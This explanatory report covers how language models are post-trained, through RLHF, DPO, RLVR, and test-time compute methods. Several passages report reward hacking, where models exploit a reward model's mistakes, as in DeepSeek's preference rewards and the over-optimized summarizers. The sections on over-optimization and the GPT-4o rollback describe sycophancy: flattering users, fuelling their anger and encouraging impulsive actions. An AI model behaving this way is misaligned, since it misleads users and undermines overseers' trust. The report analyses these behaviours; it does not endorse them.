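The experiment is good evidence that a few examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, but it doesn't show that RLHF is unnecessary. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so comparing it with LIMA can't isolate the effect of RLHF. A fairer comparison was with a version of Alpaca that had LIMA's base model and was trained on 52,000 examples. People preferred LIMA, which suggests that the quality of examples matters more than their number, but neither model was trained with RLHF. GPT-4 was better than LIMA on 57% of the prompts. After training on 13 safety examples, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

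Later evidence is mixed on whether post-training teaches only format. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which imitation training mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, and others in which teaching a model new facts at this stage made it invent more false information. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training largely preserved models' internal representation of a text and changed how they used it to answer. But in Gemma 3 and one version of Olmo 3, less information was available at the point where the model answered. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and others in which performance kept rising with more fine-tuning data, which is hard to explain if post-training teaches only format.

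The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to have an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. Programs using the base versions of SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could already perform strongly, but post-training made the required program far shorter. On this view, the ability comes from pretraining, and post-training makes it much easier to access.

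*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't settle the question either. Imitating good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong drift penalty may only make existing behaviour more common. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the model that would maximize the penalized reward exactly:

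π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, but language models give almost every response some probability. With β at 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, so in theory the penalty allows enormous changes.

Sampling is a tighter limit in practice, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses, so a solution the model found once in a billion attempts would almost certainly never have earned a reward. This limit, the small amount of compute and the small model's weak HellaSwag score all suggest that RLHF in InstructGPT mostly made existing abilities easier to access. It is less clear whether the same is true of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers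 now run for much longer.

### Over-optimization

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes, and a model trained to maximize its score learns to exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. People's ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, until summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be worse. The reward model also wrongly favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

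*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a way to study the problem without collecting new human ratings. A "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled the data used to train a second one. The researchers then optimized a language model against the second while tracking its score from the first. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − c ln d)

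where α and c are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. The score peaks and then falls, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance whatever the constants are. If α were three times c, for example, the peak would come at a distance of 7.4 and all the gain would be gone at 20.

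In these experiments, the drift penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance. It seems mainly to limit how far the model drifts, so developers still have to choose how far to let it go. InstructGPT did best with the penalty's weight, β, at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly with β at 0 or 2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how far a model can move with a particular amount of preference data.

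### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and others in which people preferred sycophantic responses to correct ones at significant rates. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score agreement higher.

Even a small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose a starting model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.05 points higher than an otherwise equal correction. With β at 0.02, the odds of agreeing in the best possible model are multiplied by e^2.5, or about 12, so that model would agree 92% of the time. Real training usually stops before that point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational and often left unclear whether the reward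 model, the training algorithm or their combination was responsible.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million at the time.

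The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, the combined model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. The trial was a poor way to detect the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

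More preference ratings of the same kind would only teach the reward model its bias towards agreeable answers more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because a choice between two responses can't distinguish a better answer from a more agreeable one. That claim is too strong, because labellers who check the facts can tell the two apart, and by OpenAI's account a different reward signal had been limiting sycophancy.

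### Direct preference optimization

RLHF with PPO is complicated, since it needs a separate reward model and the language model has to keep generating responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that avoids both. It starts from the formula for the best possible model and solves it for the reward:

r = β ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

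loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. Every term is a probability that a language model can calculate, so developers can train directly on a fixed set of pairs. In the pumpkin example, the loss starts at 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of response A and halving that of B lowers it to 0.626.

The original DPO paper reports that the method worked as well as or better than existing methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. It left open whether over-optimization would still occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. With GPT-4 as the judge, models' win rates rose and then fell along the same kind of curve as in ordinary RLHF. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Errors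 in the preference data therefore remain even without a reward model.

### Feedback from AI models

Another way to simplify RLHF is to have a model make the comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles, and its choices replace some of the human labels. Zhou and colleagues say the 2023 version of Claude in their comparison was trained this way. They also tested GPT-4 as a judge on 50 examples, and it agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with each other (82%).

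Models can write the prompts too. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 prompts and used a base model to generate 100 million more. It sorted these into a million groups and drew from different groups in each round of training, so that common requests would not crowd out unusual ones. Using models this way makes feedback much cheaper, but the new model also learns the AI judge's biases, so developers still need people to check the results.

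### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now one part of a longer process, as in the post-training of Olmo 3. In 2025, OpenAI described combining many rewards, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and is liked by users. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Preferences remain useful for tone, advice and open-ended writing, which have no such check and are a large part of what people use chat models for.

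## How do models learn to use longer reasoning?

RLHF relies on people because no program can tell whether a piece of advice is good. In mathematics and coding, a program often can check the result, and developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason at length. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. RLVR uses training compute, but much of its benefit is that the trained model can use extra inference compute well.

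### Why writing out steps helps

A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, in a fixed number of successive layers. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, all the work must fit into one pass through those layers. A chain of thought loosens this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. To add 100 numbers, for example, the model can write down a running total and do one easy addition at a time. Writing 1,000 tokens before answering lets it do about 1,000 times as much computation as answering immediately.

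Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as adding up to 500 numbers. All five had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, discussed below. The length of correct answers grew roughly as a power of the number of items. Larger models could handle longer lists. Additions typically started to fail at about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. But larger models didn't consistently need fewer tokens for the same list, so on these tasks they still had to write out the steps.

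Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could get earlier models to write out a chain of thought, which helped considerably. The gains were limited because a base model imitates the text it has read, and people usually publish a finished solution without the false starts and checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the same criticism of the worked examples people write for imitation training. A model trained only on polished solutions has seen few examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through and trying another approach, so a longer chain gives it more chances to go wrong without making it better at recovering.

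### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason this way, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. The charts showed both trends but left out the absolute amounts of compute.

DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The training used only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples to imitate. The prompt asked the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that, during long training runs, the model being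 trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and scores each one against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i, its advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

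PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a second network about as large as the model itself to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and compute. It keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can change the model and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move much further from its starting point than with a fixed reference.

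### Longer answers without a reward for length

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. On hard problems, attempts that included checking and a change of approach were more often correct, so training made such attempts more common. The word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the model's reasoning. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

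Some of the extra length was wasted, since the finished model still reasoned too long about simple questions. The behaviour also built partly on pretraining, where the base model's data included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in pretraining, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, further imitation training, and a second round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit them.

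| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate in preference comparisons) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

RLVR alone had already produced nearly all of the final model's mathematical ability, but not a good assistant.

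Early RLVR seems to have improved models mainly by making longer reasoning useful. In his late 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably derived. With chains of thought of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of the gain came from its ability to make productive use of chains about 30 times longer.

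### Predicting the return on RLVR compute

This training used little compute at first. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Developers then quickly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord cites a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggesting that this stage had used about as much compute as pretraining.

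To predict what such increases bring, Khatri's team fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 5,000 processor-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the model solves 40% of the problems after 5,000 hours, 56% after 50,000 and 58% after 100,000, so the final doubling of compute adds less than two percentage points.

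The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours. In its largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results over the next 50,000 hours closely followed the prediction. Some technical choices changed the ceiling, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised it from 52% to 61%. Others, such as the order of the tasks, mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so researchers who rely on a short comparison can choose the wrong method.

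The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a harder test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, continued to step 350, and also tested other kinds of task. The curves predicted results well in mathematics but less well in coding and planning. A model trained on mathematics alone kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The S-curve and the logarithmic line were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a developer may not be able to tell from early results whether improvement will soon level off.

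The return on reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one scaling law to both stages. It reports that the amount of pretraining data largely determined how quickly reinforcement learning improved a model, and that model size helped less. With a small total budget, pretraining contributed most of the final performance. Pretraining therefore remains necessary, and RLVR adds to its value.

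### Does RLVR teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts adds little to its pass@1 score, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

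Checking whether a model solves each problem at least once in many attempts can reveal losses that an average hides. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves on 5% and 2% of attempts, and the trained model on 90% and 0%. Training has raised pass@1, the average success rate, from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only one.

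Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one test, and found that the base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them.

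Yue's team also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, though they checked only two problems. In contrast, a model that had learned from R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger model did extend what it could solve. The team left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same.

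Later results show that the claim does not always hold. Cheng and colleagues most often saw the same decline in mathematics, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, results improved or declined depending on whether the training tasks included code. They also cite a 2025 study, *ProRL*, in which prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

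Solving a wider range of problems doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in 100,000 to one in 100, a problem that looked impossible at 1,024 attempts becomes solvable, though the base model could have solved it with more attempts. Cheng's team compared the strategies models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. The average number of strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

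Plain RLVR does poorly on the hardest problems because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at or just beyond the model's limit, then running RLVR. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions supplied something that reinforcement learning had not found alone, so the result is closer to Yue's position than the paper's title suggests.

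For the fairly short training runs that outsiders can study, Yue's description is mostly right, but it makes the effect sound smaller than it is. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in 87 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Although the model could already do each step, users would see it go from almost always failing the task to usually completing it. Outside of benchmarks, there is also often no checker to pick the one correct answer out of 256.

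### One bit per attempt

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord makes the more basic argument that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a well-trained model can already predict much of that, so Ord estimates that each pretraining token provides about 3 bits of new information. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before learning whether it passed or failed, which provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. If an agent's task takes a million tokens, the maximum is a millionth of a bit per token.

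Each attempt supplies at most one bit of information on average, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds only once in 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits.

The 5.3 million answers R1-Zero generated during reinforcement learning supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than a megabyte. Assuming 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, 8 million times as much. Reinforcement learning used less compute, but it also yielded about 300,000 times less information per processor-hour. It still raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

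Ord's explanation is that RLVR teaches narrow skills in great depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so earlier models had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Ord also concedes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in web text has little value.

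A blog post on beren.io, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), develops that last point. Most bits in pretraining concern details such as the exact wording of a sentence, while the single bit from RLVR is entirely about whether the model completed the task. The post notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation gives feedback on every token. It adds that RLVR can't teach a language from scratch and works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. The post calls its explanation speculative, but it is plausible, because ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand strategies that the model already has. Ord's calculation and Yue's experiments therefore both suggest that RLVR is efficient at selecting among a model's existing abilities but is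 a poor way to supply missing knowledge.

In another essay, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare scaling reinforcement learning with scaling inference. On the AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such large increases were practical while reinforcement learning used very little compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that scaling reinforcement learning would soon stop producing gains for little extra compute.

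Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with missing numbers. It adds that the method Khatri's team studied improved more than twice as fast with compute as ordinary GRPO, so the slope of early OpenAI models may not apply to later ones. Epoch AI still agrees that extra inference often looks cheaper than more training for tasks a model can already solve. However, a developer pays for training once and pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

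### The supply of gradable tasks

RLVR needs little human-written text, but it needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Repeating these tasks does less harm than repeating text in pretraining, since the model writes new answers on every pass. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a 2025 study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, in which training on the same mathematics problems as many as 25 times worked almost as well as training on new ones.

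A model trained with GRPO also stops learning from a problem once it gets the answer right every time, and it learns little from problems that are far too hard for it. If the chance of success is one in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

Checking a model's answers is easiest in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the tests took too long to run, and it found it hard to build reliable rewards for writing. Many jobs have no single correct result to compare an answer with.

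Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, thinks this shortage will force laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports his argument that language models generalize poorly and that training data barely covers most economically important skills. "Most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment," Ho writes. A record of how an expert did a job shows one good approach, but not whether a different approach would also have worked, and a reward has to score both. Ho's first products include data for complex analyses in bioinformatics, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time.

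Ho is starting a business that sells such data and so has a financial interest in the forecast, though it is close to willdepue's estimate of $100 billion a year by 2030. The forecast's weakest point is its assumption that skills transfer poorly between fields. If training on mathematics reliably improved legal or laboratory work, developers could manage with far fewer kinds of task. Cheng's team trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Developers can't yet rely on transfer, so they have to build tasks and checks for each field they want a model to master.

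## How can extra compute improve an answer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, and lengthening that chain is one way to use more compute on a question. The model can also answer the question many times and use a rule to choose among the answers, or work on several partial answers at once and drop the weak ones early. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these three approaches because they use different amounts of compute and fail in different ways, though many systems combine them.

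### Extending one line of reasoning

In the simplest approach, the model keeps working on a single answer. When the model is about to stop, a controlling program blocks the ending, adds a short instruction to check the work, and lets the model continue until it has used a set number of tokens. The model can also write a complete answer, read it and revise it.

Sixteen versions of a 1,000-token solution take about 16,000 tokens. Tokens late in a long chain also cost more than early ones, because attention has to cover everything written so far. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the FLOP for each token as

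2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context)

where N is the number of parameters, width is how many values the model uses to represent a token, and context is the number of tokens so far. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so at a context of about 30,000 tokens attention takes as much compute as everything else. By this formula, one chain of that length takes roughly 1.5 times as much compute as thirty separate chains of 1,000 tokens. It also takes far longer to finish, since separate chains can run at the same time.

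Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. The training examples showed up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy kept rising beyond the fourth revision. But because the earlier answers in the examples were always wrong, the model had not learned to keep a correct answer, and it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The team therefore kept every version and chose among them with a vote or a verifier. With this selection step, revising in sequence did slightly better than writing the same number of independent answers.

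The main weakness of a single line of reasoning is that the model has no alternative to compare it with. If the model misreads the question at the start, every later step builds on that error unless the model notices it.

### Sampling many complete answers

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question k times, choosing tokens with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A program then extracts the final answers, and a rule picks one. This takes k times the compute of a single answer, plus any compute needed to pick one.

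If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Reaching 95% takes 149 attempts and 99% takes 228, so each additional percentage point takes more attempts than the last.

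Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. If every problem had offered a 15.9% chance, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. Real problems vary widely in difficulty, so extra attempts quickly solve the easy ones and then make slow progress on the rest. The team found that the share of problems solved at least once, which they call coverage, often follows

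coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, compared with a measured 29.6%. It predicts 65% for 1,000 attempts, so quadrupling the largest number of attempts would add about nine percentage points.

Several attempts by a cheap model could also cost less than one by an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total. A single attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. But repeated sampling doesn't help if a model almost never writes a correct solution. On a set of programming contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.02% to 7.1%, while the older Pythia models solved none of the problems.

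### When voting helps and when it hurts

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs one answer. The simplest method is to pick the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 chains of thought per question, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its response gave almost the same accuracy (74.1%) when the probability was adjusted for length, but only 59.9% when it was not. The method needs no extra training or verifier, but it works only where answers are short enough to match exactly.

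Voting makes the model's most common answer more certain, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. The chance that it wins a vote among K attempts, with K odd, is

Σ C(K, j) p^j (1 − p)^(K−j), summed over all j greater than K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the K attempts.

| Attempts | Right answer wins if p = 0.6 | Right answer wins if p = 0.4 |
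|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, it will almost certainly win a large vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, that answer will almost certainly win instead.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, again with two possible answers. Accuracy is 65.0% with one attempt, 66.2% with three, 62% with 11 and 51% with 101. The easy questions reach nearly 100% within a few votes, while the hard ones keep getting worse. For such a mixture, the best number of attempts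 is approximately

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

where α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success on easy and hard ones. This gives 2.8 in the example. In experiments with GPT-3.5, accuracy on high-school physics questions followed the same rise and fall.

Voting also discards correct answers that appear only rarely in repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 8B attempt each problem in a sample from MATH, a harder mathematics test, up to 10,000 times. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts used a hundred times more compute and raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or from a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because neither method could pick out most of the new correct answers.

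### Why the verifier limits the gain

Picking out a rare correct answer requires a verifier that can recognize it. Formal proofs can be verified exactly. In the programming language Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, so a wrong proof cannot pass. If the checker fails to accept a correct proof, for example because it runs out of time, the model can write more proofs. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended question.

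Most verifiers also accept some wrong answers. Suppose a program returns the first answer that passes, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that the returned answer is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.01, the result is 67%. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but they can't raise accuracy above 67% for that question. If a better verifier lowers f to 0.001, the cap rises to 95%.

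In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a more thorough, hidden set to decide which programs worked. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the hidden ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

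The team then subtracted a penalty for every faulty program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten even if compute was free, because the tasks that still had no passing program after several attempts were also the ones where a faulty program was most likely to pass. When the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number for some weak models was zero. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so developers can increase the number of useful attempts by writing better tests.

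Tests also sometimes reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. Of 122 contest problems with known solutions in Python, 35 had tests that rejected some of those solutions. Such errors waste attempts and make a model look weaker than it is.

Many tasks have no mechanical check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, written as ordinary proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Generating a thousand of them would have been easy, but experts would have had to read them to find any that were correct.

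Formal proofs remove most of that work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a later set of ten OpenAI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but Willison points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If nine in ten had failed, each success would have cost up to $20,000 with the failures included. Failed attempts waste only money when an exact verifier is available, because it rejects incorrect proofs automatically.

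### Searching over partial answers

Checking partial answers can save far more compute than checking complete ones. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so the model would write about 10,000 steps to get one correct solution. If a reliable verifier could check each step as the model wrote it, the model would need about two tries per step, or 20 in total.

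Snell and colleagues approximated such a verifier with a process reward model, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. They trained it by having the language model complete solutions many times from each intermediate step and recording how often the final answer was right. Beam search then works as follows, here with 16 candidates and a branching factor of four:

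1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four different continuations of each, which makes 16 again.
4. Scoring and writing repeat until the solutions are complete, and the reward model helps choose among the final answers.

Lookahead search scores candidates more carefully at step 2. The model writes a few more steps from each candidate, and the reward model scores the result. The table gives the approximate compute for a 1,000-token solution, excluding the verifier.

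| Method | Tokens written | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | No second chance |
| 16 revisions in sequence | 16,000 | Slow, and can spoil a correct answer |
| 16 independent answers | 16,000 | Needs a good way to choose |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 16,000 | May drop the correct line early |
| Lookahead search, three steps ahead | 64,000 | Costs more and relies more on the verifier |

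Checking independent answers with a verifier as large as the model roughly doubles the compute, even if the verifier writes nothing, because reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

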